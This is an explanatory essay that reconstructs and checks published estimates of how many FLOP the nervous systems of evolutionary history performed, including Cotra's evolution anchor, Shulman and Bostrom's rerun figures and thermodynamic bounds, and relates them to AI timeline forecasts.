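# How much computation evolution used to produce the human brain, and what that says about AI timelines

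## What is being estimated, and where the idea came from

Animals have had nervous systems for somewhat less than a billion years. Over that time, natural selection produced the human brain from loose nets of nerve cells, and some forecasters of artificial intelligence (AI) treat the whole history as one long computation. They try to estimate how many arithmetic operations all those nervous systems performed, and then ask whether engineers will need about as many to build a machine with human abilities. The estimate is uncertain by many factors of ten, and its implications for engineers are even more disputed.

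People estimate this number to help forecast when human-level AI could be built. The price of computing power has been falling for decades, so anyone who knew how many operations it takes to create a human-level machine could work out roughly when somebody would be able to afford them. Nobody knew that figure when these estimates began, so forecasters used evolution as a stand-in, since it is known to have produced human-level intelligence at least once.

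### Totals, rates, and the cost of training

The unit of computation is the floating-point operation (FLOP), which is one addition, subtraction, multiplication or division of two numbers that a computer stores in a form like scientific notation. FLOP is used for a total amount of computation, and FLOP/s for the number of operations per second. Older papers often write the rate as "FLOPS", which is easy to misread as a plural. The quantities are so large that writers compare them by orders of magnitude, or factors of ten.

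For scale, a V100, a graphics chip that cost about $10,000 in 2020, performs up to 10^14 FLOP/s, according to Joe Carlsmith's *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes to Match the Human Brain* (2020), written for the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy. The later H100 is roughly ten times as fast. Epoch AI estimated in *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* that the equivalent of about 16 million H100s was operating worldwide at the end of 2025, which comes to roughly 10^22 FLOP/s.

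Legal thresholds for large AI models are a convenient yardstick for total computation. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, cite thresholds of 10^25 FLOP in the European Union's AI Act and 10^26 FLOP in the United States' AI Diffusion Framework. A big training run in 2026 uses roughly that much computation. Performing 10^26 FLOP would take a single V100 about 30,000 years, or all the world's AI chips running together at full speed less than two hours.

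Those thresholds apply to training compute, the total number of FLOP used to produce a system. Running compute is the rate at which the finished system must calculate in order to work, measured in FLOP/s. Karnofsky's *Forecasting transformative AI* describes training for lay readers as trial and error on a massive scale. A neural network, a program full of adjustable numbers, starts with random settings. Engineers give it a photograph labeled "dog" or "cat", and the training procedure adjusts the settings so that the network does slightly better on similar pictures. They repeat this, perhaps a million times. Each try means running the network at least once, so training takes at least the compute for one run multiplied by a very large number of tries.

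The same distinction applies to people. A brain does some amount of computation each second, and producing that brain also took computation. The computation used in production is harder to define, because it isn't obvious whether to start counting at birth or when the first neuron evolved.

### Moravec's estimate of the brain

The early forecasts considered only the computation needed to run a human-level intelligence. In the early 1970s, the roboticist Hans Moravec was trying to make a mainframe see in stereo, and found it far too slow even for that basic task. His adviser John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI, thought that existing computers were fast enough for human-level intelligence and that the theory was missing. In *Robot Predictions Evolution*, Moravec (2004) recalls that he doubted this and tried to quantify his doubt. He compared switching operations in the brain with those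 in computer circuits and estimated that matching the brain would take about 10^12 operations per second. The machines AI researchers used at the time managed 10^6.

Moravec redid the estimate for his 1988 book *Mind Children*, this time starting from the retina because he thought he understood what it does. *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Chapter 3* (Moravec, 1998) sets out a later, clearer version of the method step by step. The retina sends signals down about a million nerve fibres, each signalling an edge or a movement in one patch of the image. A robot vision program takes about 100 instructions to detect one edge or movement, so a million detections take 100 million instructions. The retina repeats all of these detections about ten times a second, so a computer needs 10^9 instructions per second to match it. In 1988 Moravec scaled this figure up to the whole brain by number of neurons,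 which gave 10^13 instructions per second. In the 1990s he scaled by volume instead, since brain neurons tend to be much larger than retinal ones, and got 10^14.

The weak point is the premise about the retina. Carlsmith notes that the retina does much more than find edges and motion. It can also anticipate movement and signal when something expected doesn't appear. Estimates based on neural networks that predict the retina's output give 10^13 to 10^14 FLOP/s for the retina alone, though he has little confidence in them. His preferred method starts from the connections between neurons, called synapses. The brain has 10^14 to 10^15 of them, and if each neuron fires 0.1 to 1 times a second, then 10^13 to 10^15 signals cross a synapse every second. Allowing 1 to 100 FLOP for each signal gives 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s. Moravec's 1988 figure is at the bottom of that range. Carlsmith thinks it more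 likely than not that 10^15 FLOP/s is enough to do what a brain does, given the right software.

In *Mind Children*, Moravec projected that a $10 million supercomputer would reach 10^13 operations per second before 2010, and a $1,000 personal computer by 2030. The 2010 date applied only to hardware, but critics often shorten the projection to a forecast of human-level AI in 2010. *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (Yudkowsky, 2021), which argues against the whole family of biological estimates, opens by attributing roughly that prediction to Moravec. The hardware forecast did well. In 2004 Moravec reported that Virginia Tech had connected 1,100 Macintosh computers for about $6 million and measured more than 10^13 operations per second. By 2020 a single V100 GPU exceeded that figure about tenfold.

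Computers reached the computing power Moravec had estimated for the brain roughly when he predicted, but nothing resembling a human mind came with them. His estimate may have been too low, but he also knew of a more basic problem, which is that a fast enough computer still needs algorithms to run. In his 1974 plan, the growing machine would itself be "a platform to evolve the algorithms." He estimated how much computing power the machine would need, but not how much computation it would take to evolve the algorithms.

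### From running a brain to producing one

Machine learning let critics of the hardware forecasts state their objection more sharply. Carlsmith's version is that somebody needs the hardware to train an AI system as well as the hardware to run it. DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero, for example, learned to play Go from about five million games. The need for training makes forecasting harder, because training compute is a much larger and less familiar quantity than the speed of a brain. But training converts computation and data into software that nobody would know how to write by hand, so an estimate of training compute also gives at least a rough measure of how difficult the software is to create, which the older forecasts had left out.

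Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at Open Philanthropy, wrote *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (Cotra 2020), a draft report that became a standard reference for AI forecasters. She estimated how much computation it would take, with the methods of 2020, to train a transformative AI, meaning one whose effect on the world is at least as large as that of the Industrial Revolution. She made six estimates, each based on a biological quantity, and combined them with trends in prices and spending to reach a median date of around 2050.

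One of the six, the evolution anchor, equates the training requirement with the computation that all animal brains performed between the first neurons and modern humans. Cotra put this at about 10^41 FLOP, fifteen orders of magnitude above the American legal threshold. The lifetime anchor is based on what one brain computes while growing up. The genome anchor assumes a model that takes about as much compute to run as a brain but has only as many adjustable numbers as the human genome has bytes, about 750 million. The other three are neural network anchors, for short, medium and long horizons, which extrapolate from the training needs of existing networks to those of a network about as powerful as the brain.

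Epoch AI's guide to Cotra's report describes the horizon length as roughly the amount of data needed to tell whether a change to the model has made it better or worse. Feedback comes almost at once for a network that predicts the next word, but it might take months for one that is learning to run a business, and each lesson then takes correspondingly more computation. Cotra's short horizons run from a second to about 17 minutes of experience, and her long ones reach 32 years. Her median estimate rises from about 10^31 FLOP for short horizons to 10^38 for long ones, with the median for the genome anchor in between.

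The lifetime anchor is the most useful one to compare with evolution, because both start from a direct count of biological computation. At 10^15 FLOP/s, a brain that takes a billion seconds (about 32 years) to reach its peak performs 10^24 FLOP. That is less than the amount that now brings a model under the EU's rules. Cotra thought this estimate was too low and raised her median for the hypothesis to about 10^28 FLOP. She pointed out that artificial networks learn from far more experience than people do, and that GPT-3, a language model, had taken in roughly a hundred lifetimes' worth of reading. Companies had also already come close to using 10^24 FLOP without producing anything transformative.

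Another of her reasons is that a newborn may already have a good deal in place, such as a feel for faces, for the structure of language and for how solid objects behave. If so, a count that starts at birth leaves out the computation that produced these abilities and, above all, the computation that made the human brain so quick to learn from a few examples. The evolution anchor includes all of that, on the assumption that engineers would have to rediscover what evolution found and would search about as efficiently as natural selection did.

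### What evolution shows about engineers

The use of evolution as evidence about AI is older than any of these counts, and in its original form it involved no arithmetic. Moravec compared the situation in 1976 to the early days of aviation, when birds, bats and insects had already shown that something heavier than air could fly. The philosopher David Chalmers later reduced the thought to two premises. As Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, has it, the argument runs like this:

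1. Evolution gave rise to intelligence at the human level.
2. If evolution managed that, then people can build AI of at least that level before long.

It follows that such AI will arrive before long, unless something like a war or a deliberate ban prevents it. The argument for the second premise is that evolution has no foresight, and people, who have some, should be able to produce the same result much faster.

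Chalmers considers the objections that evolution may have had supernatural help, gone through a history too complicated ever to reproduce, or been extraordinarily lucky. He responds by adding "mechanically and nonmiraculously" to both premises. Anyone who thinks the process took a miracle or an absurd amount of luck must then reject the first premise openly, and the second becomes easier to accept. This makes the argument clearer but doesn't resolve the worry about luck.

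The argument is also very loose about time, since by "before long" Chalmers means within centuries. He did not think hardware trends could narrow this down, because he saw finding the right algorithms as the main obstacle. The two premises also don't specify a method, so the conclusion is the same whether engineers evolve programs, copy a brain neuron by neuron, or train a network.

*How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, by Carl Shulman and the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012), distinguishes two arguments that this vagueness had obscured. One is the argument from problem difficulty. Evolution produced human intelligence, so the task must have been "non-hard" for evolution, meaning roughly that a smooth path of small improvements led to it and that most planets with life would produce it too. A problem that is non-hard for a blind process cannot be extremely difficult for engineers, and engineers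 usually solve problems that are not extremely difficult.

The argument depends mostly on the step from evolution having produced intelligence to engineers being able to do so, and Shulman and Bostrom point out that evolution cannot support that step. Confidence in the ingenuity of AI researchers has to come from elsewhere. With enough of that confidence, the evolutionary premises become unnecessary, since sufficiently clever researchers would succeed even at problems that blind search could never solve. The argument still has some appeal, and a person could accept every step of it without any idea of how many operations evolution used. It contains no FLOP figure, and adding one would not directly strengthen or weaken it.

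The argument from evolutionary algorithms keeps the premises about evolution but relies on brute force instead of engineers' ingenuity. Engineers would write a program that varies and selects artificial creatures, as natural selection did, and let it run. If producing intelligence was non-hard for evolution, the program should produce something comparable, provided that computers are fast enough to simulate the relevant part of evolutionary history within a human timescale. Judging whether they will be requires an estimate of how much computation evolution used and a forecast of computing power. Shulman and Bostrom concluded that a straightforward re-enactment would stay out of reach even after another century of Moore's law, the long-running exponential growth in computing power. The argument could survive only if engineers found ways to run the search far more efficiently than nature did.

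Cotra's evolution anchor takes its number from this kind of reasoning, but she did not suppose that anyone would simulate a billion years of animal evolution. The 10^41 FLOP could train one enormous network, or a smaller one on vastly more data. Only the efficiency of the search carries over from biology, meaning the amount of computation it takes to find a mind by searching. Nothing in the argument from evolutionary algorithms implies that this amount should be the same for natural selection and for a method that engineers designed.

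## Adding up the operations of every nervous system

Cotra's figure of 10^41 FLOP is the product of three numbers: how long nervous systems have existed, how many animals were alive at a typical moment, and how many operations one animal's nervous system performs each second.

total FLOP = duration in seconds × average population × FLOP/s per animal

Cotra put the duration at 10^16 seconds and the average population at 10^21 animals. For the rate per animal, she used 10^4 FLOP/s, her estimate for a nematode, a tiny roundworm. Multiplying the three gives 10^41 FLOP, which would take all the world's AI chips at the end of 2025 about 300 billion years to perform.

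Cotra spent less time on this hypothesis than on any of her other five, and expected that more research could easily improve the inputs. Other people's more detailed counts of worms, insects and neurons make it possible to check her numbers and see how much the total depends on each.

### How long there have been neurons

Nearly all animals have neurons, so Cotra dated the first nervous systems to when animals split off from the other organisms with complex cells. TimeTree, an online database of such splits, put that split at about 600 million years ago. That is about 1.9 × 10^16 seconds, which she rounded to 10^16.

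A few lines later she describes the same period as about a billion years, which would be 3 × 10^16 seconds. *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report* (Ahuja and Schmidt, 2023) repeats the mismatch in restating her inputs, equating 10^9 years with 10^16 seconds. Using the full billion years would raise the total from 10^41 to 3 × 10^41 FLOP. That change is small by the standards of this estimate, and the duration is the least uncertain of the three inputs.

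### How many worms there are

Cotra took her population figure from Reducing Suffering's *How many wild animals are there?*, a page by Brian Tomasik that collects published animal counts and fills the gaps with what he calls "amateur estimates". Tomasik puts the number of living nematodes between 10^20 and 10^22. Soil studies generally find 10^5 to 10^7 per square metre, and the Earth has about 10^14 square metres of biologically productive land, so the soil alone could hold up to 10^21. A survey of the world's biomass by Bar-On, Phillips and Milo, which Tomasik reproduces, also gives 10^21. The only published total of 10^22 on his page comes from CSIRO, the Australian science agency, which gave no citation for it.

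The most careful count, *Soil nematode abundance and functional group composition at a global scale* (van den Hoogen, Geisen et al., 2019), came out a year before Cotra's report. It used 6,759 soil samples from every continent, with the worms in each counted under a microscope. A statistical model trained on these counts predicted the density of worms in each square kilometre of land from 73 maps of climate, soil and vegetation. The total was (4.4 ± 0.64) × 10^20 nematodes in only the top 15 centimetres of soil. This leaves out the sea floor and the leaf litter of tropical forests, where nematodes are plentiful, and in some samples the extraction method recovers fewer than half of the worms. The true number must be higher, so 10^21 looks about right for the present day.

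Past populations are harder to check. Cotra assumed that the number of animals with tiny nervous systems stayed roughly the same throughout the 600 million years. Van den Hoogen and colleagues found that nematodes are densest where soil is rich in organic carbon, and that nearly 39% of them live in boreal forest and tundra. There were no forests for about the first third of the period. But even if the land had no nematodes during that time, the average for soil would fall by only a third. For the total to change by a factor of ten, the worm population must have been very different from today's for most of the period, and nobody has counts that would show whether it was.

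### What one worm computes

The best-studied nematode, *Caenorhabditis elegans*, has 302 neurons. Animal Ethics' *An illustrated physiology of nervous systems in invertebrates* lists two other nematode species, with 279 and 254 neurons. BioNumbers' *Number of neurons in the central nervous system of small free-living metazoans* gives under 300 for nematodes and for rotifers, another group of microscopic animals. The number of neurons therefore varies little between nematode species, and the uncertainty is in converting neurons into FLOP/s.

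Cotra's only stated basis for her 10^4 FLOP/s is that *C. elegans* has about 7,500 synapses, which implies a little over 1 FLOP/s per synapse. She used nearly the same ratio for mice, converting 10^12 synapses to 10^12 FLOP/s. Carlsmith's figures for humans, 10^15 FLOP/s and 10^14 to 10^15 synapses, give a similar ratio of 1 to 10 FLOP/s per synapse.

Carlsmith's assumptions about how often a synapse carries a signal and how many FLOP each signal takes imply between 750 and 750,000 FLOP/s for the worm's 7,500 synapses. Cotra's 10^4 FLOP/s is near the middle of that range on a logarithmic scale. The range is only a rough guide, because Carlsmith's assumptions are for neurons that fire in spikes, and most nematode neurons signal through gradual changes in voltage.

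The total is a little under 10^39 FLOP if every input is at the low end of its range, and about 2 × 10^44 if every input is at the high end. The rate accounts for a factor of 1,000 in that spread, the population for a factor of 100 and the duration for a factor of only three. All three are unlikely to be wrong in the same direction by the full amount.

In the 2026 Astral Codex Ten retrospective *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, the blogger Scott Alexander gives the evolution anchor as 10^45 FLOP, which is higher than any of these combinations. It is also 10,000 times Cotra's own figure of 10^41, which Epoch AI's guide to her report also gives. Ahuja and Schmidt list a variant of 10^45, but it comes from an energy-based estimate by Ege Erdil.

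The anchor's multiplication includes only nematodes. Alexander also says that Cotra dismissed all other animals as a rounding error, but her reason for using only nematodes was different, and it is open to question on other grounds.

### Whether worms dominate the sum

Cotra compared nematodes with humans, the animals with the most powerful brains. The 10^21 nematodes alive today perform about 10^25 FLOP/s in total. Seven billion people at 10^15 FLOP/s each perform 7 × 10^24, which is nearly as much. But the human population was far smaller for most of human history, and before that there were no humans. Shulman and Bostrom put the population before agriculture at under 10 million, which would make the human contribution at most 10^22 FLOP/s, a thousandth of the nematodes' total. Cotra concluded that the typical nervous system over the whole period was tiny, and she used the nematode to represent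 it.

This comparison leaves out fish and insects, which have been numerous for hundreds of millions of years. Cotra acknowledged that her worm total omitted other animals with similarly small nervous systems. Ray (2017), in *How many neurons are there?*, tried to cover all animals by multiplying the population of each major group by the number of neurons in a typical member. Ray estimated that between 3 × 10^23 and 10^24 neurons are alive today, with nematodes, fish and small land arthropods (such as insects, mites and springtails) contributing about equally.

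The even split is partly the result of a correction. A reader of Ray's post suggested that the insect total was too high, and pointed out that cutting it by a factor of ten would bring all three groups close to 10^23. The reader suspected that, as a general rule, the number of neurons per animal rises in proportion to the animal's rarity. Ray agreed that the insect figure was too high. He thought that perhaps 1 to 5% of the animals should count as larger insects, with as many neurons as a fruit fly, and the rest as more like springtails, which are much smaller.

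Copepods, the small crustaceans that make up most of the animal plankton, could have about as many neurons in total as all the nematodes. Reducing Suffering gives a rough guess of 10^18 copepods, while the table by Bar-On and colleagues lists 10^20 marine arthropods. If the higher number is right and each animal has a few thousand neurons, they add several times 10^23 neurons.

Two groups with the same number of neurons may also perform different amounts of computation. A *C. elegans* neuron has about 25 synapses, while a human one has between 1,000 and 10,000. If fish neurons had 1,000 each, then at one FLOP per second per synapse, the world's 10^23 fish neurons would perform 10^26 FLOP/s, ten times as much as the worms. The evolutionary total would then be around 10^42 FLOP, and fish would account for the largest part. The claim that worms account for most of the computation is therefore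 doubtful, but the total is more reliable, because including the neglected groups raises it only about tenfold.

Ray also made a rougher estimate for the whole history of life, using changes in biomass over time. It came to between 10^32 and 10^33 neuron-years (one neuron-year is one neuron working for a year), and Ray allowed about a factor of ten for error. That is 3 × 10^39 to 3 × 10^40 neuron-seconds. At about 33 FLOP/s per neuron, the rate for Cotra's worm, this comes to 10^41 to 10^42 FLOP. The two estimates of how much nervous tissue there has been are fairly close, but the number of operations to assign to each neuron remains uncertain.

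### The cost of simulating a neuron

People have argued about this in most detail for the human brain. In his full report, on the website of Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), Carlsmith checks his synapse-based range of 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s against other approaches. He takes estimates scaled up from computer models of the visual cortex as weak evidence that the range isn't much too low. Another approach, the limit method, estimates the most computation that physics would allow with the brain's energy supply. Carlsmith doesn't consider the method airtight, but he thinks it unlikely that matching the brain's work requires more computation than this limit. He puts the chance that it requires more than 10^21 FLOP/s at under 10%.

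Tim Dettmers, a machine learning researcher, thinks 10^21 FLOP/s is an underestimate. *Comments on the singularity is nowhere near*, a reply to his argument, treats the question as open and describes his view as quite a bit more sceptical than Carlsmith's.

Higher figures come from Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom's work on brain emulation, which means simulating a particular brain in detail. AI Impacts' *Brain performance in FLOPS* reports their estimates as 10^18 FLOP/s for a network of simple spiking neurons, 10^22 for one that reproduces the cells' electrical behaviour, and 10^25 for one that includes their chemistry. These are compatible with Carlsmith's lower figures because he estimated the computation needed to perform the same tasks as a brain, which a program could do without reproducing every current in every cell. His approach suits the evolution anchor better, since an engineer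 who wants a brain's abilities needs to simulate its chemistry only if those abilities depend on it.

Cotra assumed that a worm's synapse computes at about the same rate as a human one, so changing the estimate for the human brain while keeping this scaling changes the evolutionary total by the same factor. Carlsmith's range of 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s for the human brain corresponds to 10^39 to 10^43 FLOP for evolution. Dettmers's figure corresponds to 10^47 FLOP, and the emulation that includes chemistry corresponds to 10^51 FLOP.

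Ahuja and Schmidt object to converting brain activity into FLOP. They say the anchor assumes that FLOP in a simulated neuron accurately model brain activity, and they call the step from FLOP to intelligence "abstract and weird". Neurons don't perform floating-point operations, so each of these numbers is a judgement about what computation would be an adequate substitute.

### Shulman and Bostrom's version

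Shulman and Bostrom made a similar calculation eight years before Cotra, but they wanted to know how fast a computer would have to be to rerun the evolution of nervous systems in one year. Their answer is a rate in FLOP/s, so it has to be converted to FLOP before it can be compared with Cotra's total.

The estimate is based on neurons because an evolutionary program usually uses most of its computation to test the variants it produces. To test a candidate for intelligence, the program would plausibly have to simulate its brain as it develops, learns and thinks. Counting organisms would be misleading, since 4 to 6 × 10^30 bacteria and other single-celled prokaryotes are alive today and none has a neuron.

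Shulman and Bostrom started with insects, which dominate animal life on land by weight. A honeybee has just under a million neurons, an ant about 250,000 and a fruit fly about 100,000, while most small insects may have only a few thousand. To err on the high side, they assumed that each of the world's 10^19 insects has as many neurons as a fruit fly, which makes 10^24 neurons. They then multiplied by ten to allow for copepods, birds, reptiles, mammals and other animals, for a total of 10^25 neurons.

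That is 10 to 30 times Ray's total, and most of the gap comes from the fruit flies. According to *Cost-effectiveness accounting for soil nematodes, mites, and springtails*, there are indeed about 10^19 arthropods in the soil, but about 95% are mites and springtails. If these have about 3,000 neurons each and the other 5% have 100,000, the total is just under 10^23 neurons.

Tomasik suspects that the commonly quoted figure of 10^18 insects comes from C. B. Williams, who in 1960 extrapolated from the density of insects in soil at an agricultural research station in southeast England to the land surface of the whole world. This gave about 8 × 10^18. Williams thought that was probably too high because of Greenland and other cold regions, so he settled on 10^18 as a working figure, with 10^17 and 10^19 as the likely limits.

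Shulman and Bostrom used a range of models to estimate the computation needed to simulate each neuron. An extremely simple model takes about 1,000 FLOP/s. The Hodgkin–Huxley model, which reproduces the electrical currents across a cell's membrane, takes 1.2 million. Models that divide each neuron into many compartments need 1,000 to 10,000 times more than that. Models that treat groups of neurons as single units need 100 to 1,000 times less than the simple model, or between 1 and 10 FLOP/s per neuron.

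To fit a billion years into one year, the simulation has to run a billion times faster than real time. The required speed is therefore 10^25 neurons × 10^9 × the FLOP/s per neuron. Multiplying that speed by the 3 × 10^7 seconds in a year gives the total computation.

| Neuron model | FLOP/s per neuron | FLOP/s for a one-year run | Total FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Groups of neurons, cheapest | 1 | 10^34 | 3 × 10^41 |
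| Extremely simple | 10^3 | 10^37 | 3 × 10^44 |
| Hodgkin–Huxley | 1.2 × 10^6 | 10^40 | 4 × 10^47 |
| Many compartments, most expensive | 10^10 | 10^44 | 3 × 10^51 |

Shulman and Bostrom give the range for a one-year run as 10^31 to 10^44 FLOP/s. The top agrees with the table, but the bottom should be 10^34, which is 1,000 times higher. They don't show their working, but they may have twice subtracted the three orders of magnitude for the models that need the least computation, which would produce 10^31.

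Their own conclusion fits 10^34 better. They estimated that ordinary computers became ten times as powerful about every 6.7 years, or about 10^15 times as powerful in a century. The fastest supercomputer of the time, Japan's K computer, ran at 10^16 FLOP/s, so a century of such growth would reach 10^31 FLOP/s. That would have been just enough for the least demanding version of the rerun if the printed figure were correct. Yet they wrote that a century of Moore's law would not close the gap, which is clearly true if the figure is 10^34.

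The difference between a rate and a total causes more confusion than this slip. The printed range is a rate and Cotra's 10^41 FLOP is a total, so comparing them directly makes her estimate look close to the top of the range. After the conversion and the correction, Shulman and Bostrom's range runs from 3 × 10^41 to 3 × 10^51 FLOP, and her estimate is just below the bottom.

With the simple neuron model, their total is about 3,000 times Cotra's. A factor of about 30 comes from the number of neurons, since her 10^21 worms have only 3 × 10^23 in total. Another factor of 30 comes from assuming 1,000 FLOP/s per neuron rather than her 33, and the remaining factor of 3 comes from using a full billion years. Ray's count suggests that Cotra was closer on the number of neurons. But 1,000 FLOP/s per neuron is hard to rule out, because it implies about 10^14 FLOP/s for a human brain and 3 × 10^5 for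 a worm, both within the ranges that follow from Carlsmith's assumptions.

### Which animals to count

The next table applies that rate of 1,000 FLOP/s per neuron to every animal and shows how the total changes when only one group is counted. Each row covers 600 million years. Insects and vertebrates have existed for less time than that, but correcting for this would lower their totals by less than half. The first four rows use round numbers based on Ray's count.

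| Animals counted | Neurons alive at one time | Total FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| All animals | 10^24 | 2 × 10^43 |
| Nematodes only | 3 × 10^23 | 6 × 10^42 |
| Insects and other small land arthropods only | 10^23 | 2 × 10^42 |
| Vertebrates only (nearly all fish) | 10^23 | 2 × 10^42 |
| Direct human lineage only | 10^18 | 2 × 10^37 |

The total depends little on which large group we count. Leaving out worms and counting just the vertebrates lowers it by only a factor of ten. Humans add little to the vertebrate total, because eight billion people have about 7 × 10^20 neurons, less than a hundredth of the number in fish.

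Restricting the count to the ancestors of humans has a much larger effect. The last row assumes that the lineage always contained 10^18 neurons, which is Shulman and Bostrom's ceiling for humanity before agriculture. That figure is a guess for most of the period. An ancestral species with 300 neurons per animal would have needed 3 × 10^15 living members to reach it. But no plausible guess would bring the row close to the others, because at any one time the lineage was a single species or a few populations that still interbred.

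Cotra's wording allows both readings. She defines the anchor as the computation in all animal brains, but in the calculation she calls the 10^21 worm-sized animals "our ancestors". They can't all have been our ancestors, because the number comes from the modern population of an entire phylum with thousands of species, and no single species would have been nearly so numerous. The calculation makes sense only as an estimate for all animals.

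A good reason to count every nervous system is that natural selection was not aimed at the branch that led to people, so the computation in the other branches was part of the search. Similarly, a laboratory that trains a thousand models and keeps one has used the computation for all thousand. Counting only the human lineage relies on hindsight to exclude the branches that did not lead to people.

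On the other hand, once animal lineages separated, an improvement in the nervous system of one, such as nematodes, could not spread to others, such as fish or apes. Nematodes still have about 300 neurons, and for most of the time since the split they have affected the human brain only indirectly, for instance as parasites or as part of the food supply. In a discussion of how much computation it would take to simulate the animals' surroundings as well, a commenter on *A concern about the evolutionary anchor* doubted that the worms mattered much and preferred to base the estimate on human-sized creatures.

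How many of the side branches belong in the total depends on what they contributed to the search. If most branches had a reasonable chance of producing intelligence, a much smaller search would have been enough. If each branch had only a tiny chance, the number of branches helps explain why any of them succeeded. The figure for all animals measures the computation that nature performed. The lineage figure, around 10^37 FLOP, is closer to a floor, since it is the computation the search would have needed with perfect knowledge of which animals to follow.

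Counting every animal still leaves out anything that isn't a nervous system, and Cotra mentions two such omissions. Signalling between cells was evolving before there were true neurons, and some of that signalling may belong in the total. For early ancestors with very few neurons, simulating their DNA might also take more computation than simulating their nervous systems. Cotra didn't estimate either amount. To make up for leaving them out, she chose not to lower her total to account for ways engineers could improve on natural selection, which she called an easy "fudge".

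## Estimates from energy, genes and numbers of organisms

Estimates based on neurons require guessing how many worms were alive 500 million years ago and how many FLOP a worm's synapse is equivalent to. Sunlight is easier to measure. Physicists know roughly how much of it the Earth absorbs, and thermodynamics limits how much computation a given amount of energy can support, so together these should put an upper limit on how much evolution could have computed. Other estimates use neither neurons nor energy, and count organisms or DNA instead.

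### The energy cost of erasing a bit

Physicists call the limit Landauer's principle, after Rolf Landauer, who proposed it in 1961. It gives the least energy that a device must turn into heat when it erases one bit of information:

minimum energy per erased bit = k × T × ln 2

Here k is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10^-23 joules per kelvin, and T is the temperature of the surroundings in kelvin. The bit could be 0 or 1 before the erasure but is certainly 0 afterwards, so the device has fewer possible states and is less disordered. Under the second law of thermodynamics, total disorder can't fall, so the surroundings must become more disordered by taking in heat. At 300 kelvin, about the temperature of a warm room, the minimum is 2.9 × 10^-21 joules.

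The same reasoning applies to chemistry. A cell that builds a protein must select one of 20 amino acids at each position, and narrowing 20 equally likely options to one takes at least k × T × ln 20 of energy. *The thermodynamic efficiency of computations made in cells* (Kempes, Wolpert and colleagues, 2017) compares this minimum with the energy cells use. Adding an amino acid to a protein takes about 26 times the minimum, and copying one letter of DNA takes about 165 times. For synapses, the paper cites estimates from 10^5 to 10^8 times the minimum.

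### From sunlight to FLOP

Ege Erdil used Landauer's principle to put an upper limit on the evolution anchor. He gives a short version in *Do anthropic considerations undercut the evolution anchor*, a post mainly about whether evolution was lucky. Ahuja and Schmidt list the steps.

Erdil starts with an energy budget of 4 × 10^24 joules a year. This matches the total sunlight that the Earth absorbs, although Ahuja and Schmidt describe it as the balance between the energy the Earth receives and the energy it radiates, which is close to zero. Erdil divides the budget by 3 × 10^-23 joules, the Landauer limit at 3 kelvin (about the temperature of empty space), to get about 10^47 bit erasures a year. He then reduces this number in four steps.

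| Reason for the reduction | Divide by | Operations per year afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| The Earth's surface is at about 300 kelvin, not 3 | 10^2 | 10^45 |
| One FLOP takes 100 to 1,000 bit erasures | 10^2 to 10^3 | 10^42 to 10^43 |
| Real physical systems use far more energy than the limit | 10^4 to 10^5 | 10^37 to 10^39 |
| Most of the energy does nothing for evolution | 10^2 to 10^3 | 10^34 to 10^37 |

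Erdil settles on 10^36 FLOP a year, towards the high end, and multiplies by a billion years to get 10^45 FLOP. He considers this "sufficiently big to be safe". He describes Cotra's 10^41 as not very different, although it is 10,000 times smaller.

The first reduction only undoes the choice of 3 kelvin. The other three are rough guesses, but there is separate evidence for each. A human brain uses about 20 watts, so if it performs 10^15 FLOP/s, each FLOP uses 2 × 10^-14 joules, about seven million times the Landauer limit at 300 kelvin. Erdil's second and third reductions multiply to between 10^6 and 10^8, a range that includes this figure for the brain.

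One commenter on the post disputed that brains are inefficient. *Brain Efficiency*, which Erdil cites, gives the reasoning. A signal loses energy along the whole length of a wire or nerve fibre, and brains and chips are both mostly wiring, so a realistic minimum for a brain is far above the energy needed to erase a few bits. Erdil agreed that the simple Landauer bound was very loose. He replied that he preferred it because a loose bound is easier to justify for a process that nobody understands well, and that he had already taken off about five orders of magnitude to allow for the difference. The dispute is about why brains use so much more energy than the limit, and it doesn't change the estimate of 2 × 10^-14 joules per FLOP.

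The share of sunlight that life captures gives an upper limit for the last reduction. *Estimating the Energy Cost of (Artificial) Evolution* (Winfield) cites a figure of 3,000 exajoules (3 × 10^21 joules) a year for photosynthesis, which is about 10^14 watts, or one part in 1,300 of the energy budget. *How does the Earth system generate and maintain thermodynamic disequilibrium* (Kleidon, 2012) puts the power that photosynthetic life generates at more than 2 × 10^14 watts. By either figure, dividing by 1,000 is about right for life as a whole, and animals receive only part of what plants capture.

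### Brains and bodies as the exchange rate

Ahuja and Schmidt thought the Landauer limit was too generous, so they used a person's computational efficiency instead. Their brain approach divides the energy a human brain uses by the FLOP it performs. Their caloric approach divides the energy the whole body gets from food by the same FLOP. A person presumably does more computation per joule than the average patch of sunlit ground, so applying either rate to all of the Earth's sunlight should give an upper bound. They report upper bounds of about 6 × 10^40 FLOP for the brain approach and 2 × 10^40 for the caloric one. They suggest that people who accept the method could use the lower figure in place of Cotra's 10^41.

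The multiplication they describe gives about three million times their published bound. A billion years at 4 × 10^24 joules a year is 4 × 10^33 joules. A brain that runs at 10^15 FLOP/s on 20 watts performs 5 × 10^13 FLOP per joule, so the total is 2 × 10^47 FLOP. Using the energy needs of a whole body instead of the brain's 20 watts gives about 4 × 10^46 FLOP, still about 600,000 times the bound.

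Ahuja and Schmidt don't explain the gap. Their spreadsheet, *Thermodynamic approaches to calculating the compute cost of evolution*, lists the formula for each approach as energy divided by the energy used per FLOP, with no further discount. Their best guesses, which are lower than their upper bounds, are 8.67 × 10^37 FLOP for the brain approach and 1.79 × 10^37 for the caloric one. About 1.73 × 10^17 watts of sunlight reach the Earth. Over 10^16 seconds, at the brain's 5 × 10^13 FLOP per joule, that comes to 8.67 × 10^46 FLOP. The same calculation for a body that runs on 2,000 kilocalories a day gives 1.79 × 10^46. Both published figures are smaller than these results by a factor of exactly one billion, which is a clue to the gap.

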